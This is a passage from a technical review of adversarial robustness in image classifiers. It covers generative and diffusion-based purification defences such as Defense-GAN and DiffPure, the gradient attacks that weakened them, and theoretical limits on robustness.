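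Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain why a good model of images can be a poor classifier. They used an invertible network that can compute the exact density of an image for each class. Encoding a CIFAR-10 image takes roughly 10,800 bits, at about 3.5 bits per colour value. Knowing which of ten classes it belongs to saves at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a model trained to maximise likelihood loses almost nothing by ignoring the class. Their basic model classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding an ordinary classification loss raised this to between 83% and 84% but somewhat reduced the likelihood.

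They then tested whether the model could detect attacks by rejecting images with low likelihood. One of their attacks, the boundary attack, starts from an image of another class and moves towards the target image while keeping the wrong label. When they also required every intermediate image to get past the detector, the attack never succeeded on MNIST but always succeeded on CIFAR-10, even though it could change a CIFAR-10 image by only 33/255 in the ℓ2 norm, compared with 1.5 for MNIST.

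The MNIST result is weaker than it looks. A plain boundary attack that ignored the detector during its search fooled the classifier and escaped detection on 36–43% of digits. Fetaya and colleagues say this is because the attack could pass through unlikely images before reaching a likely one.

To find out why CIFAR-10 was so much worse, they blended pairs of real images from different classes. Blended digits had low likelihoods, and only 0.5% of pairs stayed above the detection threshold all the way from one digit to the other. On CIFAR-10, the blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than the real photographs. The detector accepted all of them, although it rejected 21.4% of real test images.

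To isolate one of the differences between MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. The digits were as easy to recognise as before, and the classifier got 98% of them right. But the model gave blended images high likelihoods, as it had on CIFAR-10. Variety unrelated to the class was therefore enough to spoil the detector. Photographs are full of such variety, in backgrounds, poses and lighting.

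Better modelling might not solve this. Fetaya and colleagues constructed an example in which a model is almost perfect, as measured by the KL divergence in both directions, but mislabels everything inside a high-dimensional ball. Hardly any data lie inside the ball, so the mistake has little effect on the divergence. Nearly half the data lie in a thin shell just outside it, so an attacker can move those points into the ball with a tiny change. The change also raises their likelihood, so the detector cannot flag it.

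### ImageNet pictures moved into the range

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) removed the representation error by changing the data instead of improving the generator. They selected 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images from ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, and trained a StyleGAN on the training images. They then replaced each photograph with the closest generated image they could find, judging closeness by pixel differences and perceptual similarity.

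Every clean image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, lies exactly in the generator's range, so η is zero and the error budget contains only the attacker's change. Lin and colleagues could therefore study what a generator can contribute without its poor coverage affecting the results.

Lin and colleagues use the generator only during training, to make adversarial examples by changing latent codes. Their defence does not project the images it has to classify. They compared it with ordinary adversarial training, which changes pixels, and with a combination of the two. In the tests, the pixel attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the latent attack could change each number in the code by up to 0.02.

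| Training | Projected images, clean | Projected images, pixel attack | Projected images, latent attack | Original photographs, clean | Original photographs, pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, pixels | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 71.1% | 37.3% |
| Adversarial, latent codes | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 74.7% | 34.6% |

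All these classifiers were trained on projected images, but they also worked on the original photographs. The combined method lost about three percentage points of accuracy on clean originals, while normal training lost more than seven. The combined method also resisted some attacks that were absent from its training. When an attacker added artificial fog to the original photographs, it was 36.3% accurate, compared with 23.3% for ordinary adversarial training.

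An imperfect generator does less damage when it supplies training examples than it does in Defense-GAN. If the generator cannot produce some kinds of picture, the classifier misses some useful examples but still receives every test photograph unaltered.

The experiment is still much easier than ImageNet classification because it has ten broad groups instead of 1,000 classes. Even so, the normally trained classifier mislabelled a quarter of the clean projected images. Projection may have removed useful detail, or the classifier may have had too little training, since Lin and colleagues trained for at most 20 passes through the data. They did not report results for a classifier trained on the original photographs, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

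Even when the range was exact, the latent attack reduced the normally trained classifier's accuracy to 0.3% using only images that the generator can produce.

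## Why an accurate generator is still not enough

Projecting an image onto a generator's range helps only if the classifier labels generated images correctly, including the ones an attacker would choose. When Lin and colleagues attacked latent codes, their normally trained classifier failed on the resulting images, but it also mislabelled many clean ones. MNIST is a fairer test because GANs model digits well and classifiers label almost all of them correctly.

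### Misclassified digits in the range

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked Defense-GAN on MNIST. To avoid tracing gradients through the long inversion, they searched over latent codes for a generated image that was close to a test digit x and that the classifier mislabelled, by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)).

The loss ℓ is small when the classifier makes the mistake the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Each gradient passes through the generator only once, so it does not vanish. A perfect projection would leave the resulting image unchanged, since it is already in the generator's range.

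The search always succeeded against a classifier that labelled 99.3% of clean digits correctly. It changed the digits by an average ℓ2 distance of about 2.1, compared with the 1.45 needed to attack the undefended classifier. A perfect projection would therefore force the attacker to make changes about 46% larger, but it would not stop the attack.

Some of the extra distance may be representation error, because every generated image is at least η away from x. If a misclassified generated image lies within distance r of the projection of x, the attacker needs a change of at most η + r. A more accurate generator reduces η, so it could make this attack easier.

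### Defense-GAN's imperfect projection

The same images did not reliably fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search starts from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so even when the input is a generated image, it returns a slightly different one. The attacker had looked for the smallest change that worked. Such a change usually puts the image only just inside the misclassified region, so a small shift can easily move it out again.

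Athalye and colleagues then attacked the whole system with a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attack runs the real projection to find the image that reaches the classifier, but computes the gradient as if the projection returned its input unchanged. This is roughly true of any purifier that works, so the gradient is inexact but still useful over many steps. The attack lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55% with changes of up to about 4.0 in ℓ2 distance, or 0.0051 when divided by the 784 pixels.

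The remaining 55% is weak evidence of security. In Samangouei and colleagues' original tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack could change an image by any amount, yet it fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. An attack with no limit should always succeed, because it can replace the digit with a different one. Its failure suggests that the gradients were useless to the attack rather than that the classifier was robust.

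An attacker can also allow for the projection's errors by choosing an image that the classifier still mislabels after a small shift. Ilyas and colleagues did this in the 2019 version of their paper. For each test digit they searched for a generated image within the same distance of 4.0, but they maximised the classifier's average loss over 100 random perturbations of that image. They tested the attack with two settings of Defense-GAN:

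| Defense-GAN's settings | Length of the random perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps, 20 restarts (Athalye and colleagues) | 0.5 | 3% |
| 200 steps, 10 restarts (Samangouei and colleagues) | several values from 1 to 3.5 | 5% |

With only 200 steps, the projection varied more from run to run, so the attack had to allow for larger shifts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes Defense-GAN as broken.

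An ℓ2 distance of 4.0 is large for MNIST, equivalent to turning 16 pixels from black to white. But Samangouei and colleagues had claimed robustness at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, which allows ℓ2 distances of up to 8.4, so their tests already allowed changes of this length.

A defence that relies on the projection's errors also loses accuracy on clean images because of those errors, and reducing them would make the simpler attack on generated images work again.

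### PixelDefend, MagNet and APE-GAN

Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9%, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, by approximating the gradient as they had for Defense-GAN. The attack had to run the real purification at every step and had no effect without it. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust, although PixelDefend's designers had reported a large gain.

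MagNet's designers assumed that the attacker would not know which autoencoders it used. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner therefore trained 32 autoencoders of their own. They looked for small changes to images that passed all of their detectors and still fooled the classifier after each of their reformers. Nearly all of the resulting images also fooled a MagNet with 16 other autoencoders.

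APE-GAN needed no special method, because its generator processes an image in a single pass and the attacker can compute gradients through it. In both cases the attacker aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class:

| Defence and dataset | Attack success | Mean ℓ2 change, no defence | Mean ℓ2 change, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
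| APE-GAN, MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Carlini and Wagner also found that APE-GAN's outputs were about 35% further from the original images than the attacked images were, so APE-GAN had magnified the attack. Faint lines that the attacker had added became more visible.

These three evaluations do not show why the defences failed. An autoencoder or a PixelCNN can let adversarial noise through because it models the data badly or because the noise resembles real variation in the data. The attack on Defense-GAN with a perfect projection is clearer evidence, because every image the attack produces lies exactly in the generator's range.

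### Pairs of latent codes

The attack that broke Defense-GAN is a special case of a more general search, which Ilyas and colleagues call the overpowered attack. It looks for two latent codes, z and z′, whose images are close together but get very different outputs from the classifier C:

maximise ℒ( C(G(z)), C(G(z′)) ) subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε.

Here ℒ measures how much the two outputs differ, and the distance limit comes from the error budget for invert-and-classify. The attacker is "overpowered" because neither image has to be close to a real one and the limit allows for the worst point where the projection's search could stop. If no such pair has very different outputs, invert-and-classify is safe within the budget, but finding a pair that does would not prove that a real attack exists.

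Close pairs with different labels must exist because a GAN's range is connected. A classifier that uses more than one label on that range must have a boundary somewhere, and two images on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. On CelebA, 93% of the pairs the search found met the distance limit, and in 57% of those, the classifier labelled one image male and the other female. Many of the images had features of both classes, so a person might hesitate over them too. None of them succeeded against the full invert-and-classify system, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to imperfect projection.

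The size of the change in the classifier's output is more revealing. A well-behaved classifier should be unsure on both sides of a boundary, but the KL divergence between the two outputs averaged 2.47, so its confidence often changed sharply. The attack on Defense-GAN is still stronger evidence than these pairs because it started from real test digits with known labels.

### Training on the pairs

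The same search can improve a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues started with an MNIST classifier adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They found 50 pairs of codes and changed the classifier's weights slightly to make its outputs on each pair more alike. They then ran five more passes of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated the cycle about ten times.

The generator in this experiment was a VAE, not a GAN. Searching its latent space is easier than searching over all images, and it produces examples that are not based on any particular training image. Ilyas and colleagues thought this was why the search helped. Ordinary adversarial training could reach 100% robust accuracy on the training digits but levelled off at about 90% on the test digits.

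They measured robust accuracy by attacking the usual MNIST test images with 40 steps of PGD:

| Training method | ℓ2 budget of 1.5 | ℓ2 budget of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| Adversarial training with latent pairs | 96.26% | 95.21% |

Raising the budget from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered the other two classifiers' accuracy by 14 and 22 percentage points, but lowered this one's by only about one point. This classifier may be robust well beyond the budget it trained on. But Athalye and colleagues list an attack that gains little from a larger budget as a warning sign that the gradients it follows are misleading. Using 100 steps of PGD instead of 40 made almost no difference, but that doesn't rule out misleading gradients, because more steps in an unhelpful direction would not help either.

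The method also needed careful tuning. With too many latent pairs, the classifier could overfit to flaws in the generated images and end up guessing at random. On CelebA, training against the pairs lowered the share whose two images received different labels from 57% to 22%, and the average KL divergence from 2.47 to 0.08. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that their defence still needs an accurate generator and a classifier trained to be robust within the generator's range.

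### How much protection a perfect projection can give

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) relates robustness to changes that stay within the generator's range to robustness to any change. Suppose the classifier gives the same label to every generated image within a distance R of a generated image x. If an attacker moves x by a distance t in any direction, the projection lands at most 2t from x, which is the earlier bound of η + 2ε with no representation error. A perfect projection therefore keeps the label as long as t is below R/2.

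The projection extends robustness from inside the range to everywhere, though it may reduce the robust distance by up to half. It cannot add robustness inside the range. If the closest generated image with a different label is at distance R, the attacker can always use that image.

Fawzi and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on CIFAR-10, using images from a DCGAN with a latent code of 100 numbers. The distances below are percentages of the typical length of an image when it is treated as a list of numbers. For each distance shown, a quarter of the images had a distance at or below it. The last column is half of the first, which is the robustness a perfect projection would guarantee.

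| Classifier | Distance to another label, inside the range | Distance to another label, any change | Guarantee with perfect projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 0.24% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 0.30% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0.42% |

By these figures, a perfect projection would make the two ordinary classifiers at least ten times more robust, and slightly more robust than the Wide ResNet with adversarial training alone. But they would still not be very robust. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values of about 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, and 0.48% of that is 0.13. An attacker with the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could change the label of at least a quarter of the images without leaving the generator's range.

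These distances are to the nearest change of label, and a change of label is not always a mistake. Some of the DCGAN's images could be halfway between two classes, so that a small change really alters what they show.

### Noise off the manifold and changes along it

Separating the two kinds of adversarial example requires a dataset whose manifold is known. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made one called FONTS in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. It consists of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. Because they knew how each picture was made, they could find the closest valid picture to any attacked one without a trained generator.

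They first attacked classifiers with ordinary PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, then projected the results onto the manifold. The projection was almost always the original test image, so the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles. The designers of invert-and-classify had hoped for this, since an exact projection would then remove nearly all of the adversarial noise.

Many more directions lead off the manifold than along it. If MNIST has an intrinsic dimension of 13, 771 of its 784 dimensions lead away from the manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) attributes ordinary adversarial examples to these extra directions, because a classifier can separate the data well and still be wrong about points just off the manifold.

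Stutz and colleagues then changed only the latent variables, which kept the images on the manifold. They still found adversarial examples, though these were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes also looked different, and might remove the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover in Fashion-MNIST. They counted such an image as adversarial only if its original class was still the most probable one. To ensure this for handwritten characters, they relied on approximating the manifold with a separate generative model for each class.

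As the training set grew to 40,000 images, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on test images and attacks along the manifold succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples on the manifold are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on valid images that the classifier has not seen. The link between test errors and the success of attacks along the manifold was clear on FONTS and handwritten characters but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate.

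Projection and better generalisation therefore deal with different problems. Stutz and colleagues also made classifiers considerably more accurate on FONTS by training them on examples from the manifold. A poor generator limits this remedy too. The benefit shrank as the manifold became harder to approximate, and almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST.

### Whether the vulnerability is inevitable

If adversarial examples on the manifold are generalisation errors, a very accurate classifier should have few of them, but even very few can leave it vulnerable. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) used artificial data in 500 dimensions. Each point lay on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which.

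"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. It then searched for errors by gradient descent on the surface of the spheres, so every point it tried was valid data. From a typical point on the inner sphere, the search found an error at an average distance of only 0.18. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

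The explanation is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. In 500 dimensions, 95% of the points are within about 0.09 of it. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. To keep these errors as far as possible from the other points, one would gather them into a cap around a pole, but a cap holding 1% of the sphere reaches down to about 0.10 from the equator. Gilmer and colleagues proved that no arrangement does better. If μ is the share of points that the classifier gets wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

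Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions. For the average distance to reach 0.3, the width of the gap between the spheres, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 100 billion.

The result does not apply if the error rate is exactly zero. When Gilmer and colleagues gave unlimited data to a simpler network suited to the problem, it found a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. It uses the distances between points, which are almost always about 1.41 for two points on the inner sphere and 1.84 for two on the outer one.

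MNIST is also shaped very differently from a sphere, because its images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore does not force a classifier to be as vulnerable as real ones are.

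Fawzi and colleagues proved a more general limit for data from a smooth generator. Suppose the latent codes are Gaussian, the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, and no class makes up more than half of the images. Then for any classifier at all, the share of images with a differently labelled generated image within a distance t is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2L²).

For t = 2L this is 83%. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which also limits a GAN's precision when the data lie in separate pieces. Most codes in a Gaussian latent space lie near a class boundary, however the space is divided into classes. If the generator is inaccurate but the real data are within a Wasserstein distance δ of the generated data, the corresponding limit on the average distance rises by only δ.

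The size of 2L depends on the generator. Suppose we scale the images to have the same typical length as the codes. If the code has 100 numbers and L = 1, 2L is about 20% of an image's length, which would be a very visible change. If the code had 10,000 numbers, 2L would be 2% of the length.

The theorem also applies to human vision, since it holds for any way of assigning labels. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. A generator that takes a class label can avoid the limit, because it can jump from one class to another.

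*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to generators with class labels. It reported a large gap between the theoretical limits and the robustness of the best existing classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues had seen a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where their limit was 10% of an image's length and their most robust classifier reached only 0.83% for changes that kept the image within the generator's range. These limits are too loose to explain why present classifiers are so fragile.

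*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes another result, that even perfect classifiers must have adversarial examples if the images fill a high-dimensional cube and the density of each class stays below some fixed limit. Data on a thin manifold exceed any such limit, because their density in pixel space is infinite. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself. The evidence that classifiers fail inside a generator's range is therefore experimental, and better classifiers might not fail there.

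### Images made from scratch

An attacker can generate an adversarial image from scratch instead of altering a real photograph. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) used a GAN that takes a class label as input. They chose a class, such as the digit 3, and searched for a latent code whose image the target classifier would label as something else. They added two terms to the loss, one to keep the code near a random starting point and the other to keep a second classifier, trained along with the GAN, labelling the image as a 3.

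There was no original image to compare with, so five people labelled each image and their majority answer was treated as the correct label. An attack counted as successful only if the majority chose the intended class and the classifier did not.

| Adversarially trained classifier | Success of PGD (small changes) | Success of images made from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 59.9% | 84.2% |
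| CelebA (male or female) | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two success rates measure different things. PGD could make only a small change to a given image, and any wrong label counted. The GAN could produce any image within a class, but only a particular wrong label counted. Song, Shu and colleagues also attacked two MNIST classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small changes. People who checked the misclassified images judged that between 86% and 89% of them showed the intended digit. Song, Shu and colleagues noted that this did not break the guarantees, which cover only small changes to existing images.

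Some of the images were visibly artificial. People shown one next to a real digit picked out the generated one 77–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The images also transferred only moderately to other classifiers. An adversarially trained ResNet still labelled 93.7% of the successful MNIST images correctly, so most of them depended on weaknesses of one particular network.

Projection would be little help against such images. If the defender's generator can also produce them, a perfect projection returns them unchanged, and a generator that covers more of the data can produce more of these images. Better generators also help attackers. In *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (2022), detailed image changes made with StyleGAN-XL fooled classifiers that were robust by the standards of the time.

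## Whether diffusion models remove the limit

Diffusion models preserve ImageNet photographs far better than GANs do, but attackers can still fool the classifiers that they are meant to protect.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, each real image x is mixed with random Gaussian noise n,

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n,

and a network learns to estimate the noise. The number α falls from 1 to almost 0 as the noise level t rises from 0 to 1. Because the network practises at every level, it can turn pure noise into a new picture or clean up a slightly noisy photograph.

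Every training image contributes to a diffusion model's loss, so leaving some out raises the loss, whereas a GAN can leave images out with little penalty. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites high likelihoods on test images as evidence of good coverage. The defender also doesn't have to search for a latent code, and instead adds some noise to the incoming image and uses the model to remove it. With no added noise, the image comes back unchanged, so the defender can limit how far the output drifts from the input by choosing how much noise to add.

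Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a formula for what a perfect model would return. Given an image x, it would produce the image x̂ with a probability proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) ),

where p is the density of natural images. The first factor is the prior, and the second favours images close to the input. An image covered in adversarial noise has a very low p, so it should hardly ever come out. But a natural image that the classifier happens to mislabel can have a perfectly ordinary p. Even a perfect diffusion model could therefore return it.

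### Adding noise and removing it

Nie and colleagues' method, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input, up to a chosen level t*.
2. Run the denoising process from t* back to 0, with a little fresh noise at each step.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" uses a diffusion time of t* = 0.15 for ImageNet. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.79, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.46 for pixel values between −1 and 1. An ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 changes each value by at most 0.031 on this scale, so the noise is much larger than the attack.

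Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise can only bring the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but too much noise destroys the content of the picture. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise level t* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

The noise hides less of the attack than one would expect from the pixel figures. An attack that changes all 150,528 numbers by the full budget moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 12 on this scale, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.46 in any single direction. After scaling by √α, the attack shifts the noisy image by about 23 standard deviations in the attack's direction. The defence therefore depends on the denoiser removing the attacker's pattern along with the noise, and the attacker can look for a pattern that the denoiser keeps as part of the picture.

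The first results were good all the same. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. They measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on 512 images and compared it with adversarially trained classifiers of the same design:

| Classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
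| ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 64.02% | 37.89% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 68.46% | 39.25% |
| DeiT-S (a transformer) | 73.63% | 43.18% | 66.50% | 35.50% |

DiffPure also seemed to work against attacks it had not been prepared for. When an attack slightly warped CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while a classifier adversarially trained for ℓ∞ changes kept only 4.8%.

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with StyleGAN2 inversion on high-resolution celebrity faces, using a classifier that detects eyeglasses. Inverting StyleGAN2 by searching for the best latent code gave 97.76% accuracy on clean faces but only 10.80% on attacked ones. Using a trained encoder instead of the search gave 93.95% and 75.00%, and DiffPure gave 93.77% and 90.63%. The search probably reproduced the attacker's changes along with the face, as closer matches usually do.

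### Gradients through a long random process

A white-box attacker has to calculate how a change to the input affects the image after all the denoising steps. The standard method stores every intermediate calculation, so a long process soon uses up a graphics processor's memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate images by solving a second equation backwards. This method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

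Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which let them calculate its gradient directly. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% under PGD with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the new gradients. On ImageNet, at 4/255, they measured 38.71% with a ResNet-50, close to the original figure, but that attack used only 20 iterations, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

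Later evaluations used gradient checkpointing, which saves only the intermediate images and recomputes the rest one step at a time during the backward pass. This gives exact gradients through the full process but takes more computing time. *ADBM* (2024) used it to reduce DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from an original 71.29% to 45.83%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reduced it to 41.76%.

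Du and colleagues also tried Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the method that had worked against PixelDefend. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on the same images was 86.08%, more than twice as high. The method assumes that a purifier barely changes its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this holds for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion purifiers, even on clean images.

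Software errors can weaken an attack that should be exact. Kassis and colleagues found problems in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. In some programs, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. Others omitted part of the gradient in "guided" purifiers, which use the original input to steer the denoising. One such purifier, MimicDiffusion, generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has almost no gradient to follow. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%, but this fell to 25.78% when the missing gradients were restored, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

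Because purification is random, each run changes the same image differently, so attackers usually average the gradient over several runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), argue that averaging can mislead. Suppose a perturbation is a single number r, and the loss is −(r − 1)² for half the runs and −(r + 1)² for the other half. The first half are most vulnerable at r = 1 and the second at r = −1, but the average loss is highest at r = 0, where there is no attack. Targeting either half alone would work better.

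Their attack therefore concentrates on runs that share a weakness. On CIFAR-10, it reduced DiffPure's average accuracy over ten runs to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for ordinary PGD. Kassis and colleagues dispute the explanation. With their corrected gradients, the selective attack did about as well as an ordinary one against DiffPure and clearly worse against a guided purifier. Averaging may therefore matter less than Wang and colleagues thought, at least when the gradients are accurate.

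Evaluation mistakes can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran its attack and judged each image by 50 purifications, the accuracy was 61.57%. An attack that stops the first time a random purification fails can count a chance failure as a success.

### How much robustness is left on ImageNet

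The measured success rate of a random defence depends heavily on how one counts successes. Suppose the classifier is right after a single purification of a certain image 80% of the time, independently each time. Over eight purifications, a clear majority are right 94% of the time, but all eight are right only 17% of the time. Requiring all eight to be right matters when an attacker can resubmit the same image, for example to a login system.

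The evaluations of DiffPure on ImageNet below all use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Evaluation | When an image counts as correct | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | right after one purification | 40.93% | 44.39% | 43.18% |
| Kassis and colleagues | majority of 8 right | not tested | 29.69% | 32.81% |
| Kassis and colleagues | all 8 right | not tested | 12.11% | 21.09% |
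| Du and colleagues | right on average over 50 | 22% | 34% | not tested |

When scored by majority or average, between about half and three-quarters of the original robustness remained. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images and Du and colleagues used 100, so sampling error alone is about three to five percentage points. Requiring all eight to be right is also a strict test of the defence, because the attacker could try a new set of eight after every step of the attack.

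Requiring every run to be correct is a strict test. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure classified unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly 90.98% of the time on average, but got only 76.56% of the images right on all ten runs. They also tested it on ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, where its average accuracy fell from 97.03% on clean images to 38.36% under a 4/255 attack, so having few classes evidently did not make the defence safe.

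### Coverage without robustness

Diffusion models damage clean photographs much less than GAN inversion does. In Du and colleagues' test, the two classifiers labelled 90% of the 100 ImageNet images correctly without a defence, and DiffPure reduced this to 77% for one and 81% for the other. That loss is considerable, but StyleGAN-XL could not accurately reproduce the colours and shapes of a typical photograph.

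Du and colleagues also protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained only on pictures of food. Accuracy on clean images was still 82.75%, although the model had presumably seen few ships or frogs. A GAN trained on food would have had no good match for them. But robust accuracy was only 7.65%, compared with 35.48% for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. A diffusion model can leave an unfamiliar picture largely intact, but it must be trained on the right kind of data to remove an attack.

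Attacks still succeed when the model fits the data well because its denoising network, like any other network, can make mistakes on chosen inputs. Kassis and colleagues proved that an attack with accurate gradients optimises the whole denoising process, including the output of this network, so that output need not follow the distribution of natural images. The theorem does not establish how often the attack will succeed, so the evidence that it succeeds comes from the experiments.

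The result fits other studies of how purifiers work. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that purification rarely restores the clean image and more often smooths or redirects the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the remaining robustness mainly to randomness, which makes attacks hard to aim. In Nie and colleagues' own tests, removing the random noise from DiffPure's denoising steps left clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged but lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%. Part of that drop may only reflect a weaker attack against the random version.

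These experiments do not measure how many of the harmful outputs are natural images the classifier gets wrong and how many are flawed images that a better denoiser would not produce. Nobody knows the manifold of photographs well enough to check.

Random noise protects best against fine, pixel-by-pixel patterns. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that changes whole neighbourhoods of pixels together. They limited the changes by a perceptual distance, which compares a network's internal features, instead of an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% for all three classifiers, even with a majority vote. This undermines the hope that purification would handle attacks it was not designed for, although the figures are not comparable with those at 4/255 because this attack can make larger changes to pixels.

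Purification can weaken a classifier that is already robust. Nie and colleagues reported a gain from adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier. But when Lee and Kim tested the combination with better gradients, adding DiffPure lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% with more noise. Wang and colleagues also found a loss in most of the combinations they tested. An adversarially trained classifier has learned to handle small perturbations, but not the errors the purifier introduces.

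### Purifiers in 2026

Newer methods try to improve on DiffPure. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) adjusts the image by gradient descent towards a target that combines denoised versions from several noise levels, since heavy noise removes more of the attack but light noise preserves more detail. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a version with two noise levels had a robust accuracy of 88.27% against an attack that used a one-step approximation of the gradient. Accuracy fell to 71.09% when the attack targeted the full process. Another version, which also uses a learned model of adversarial noise, kept 87.50%.

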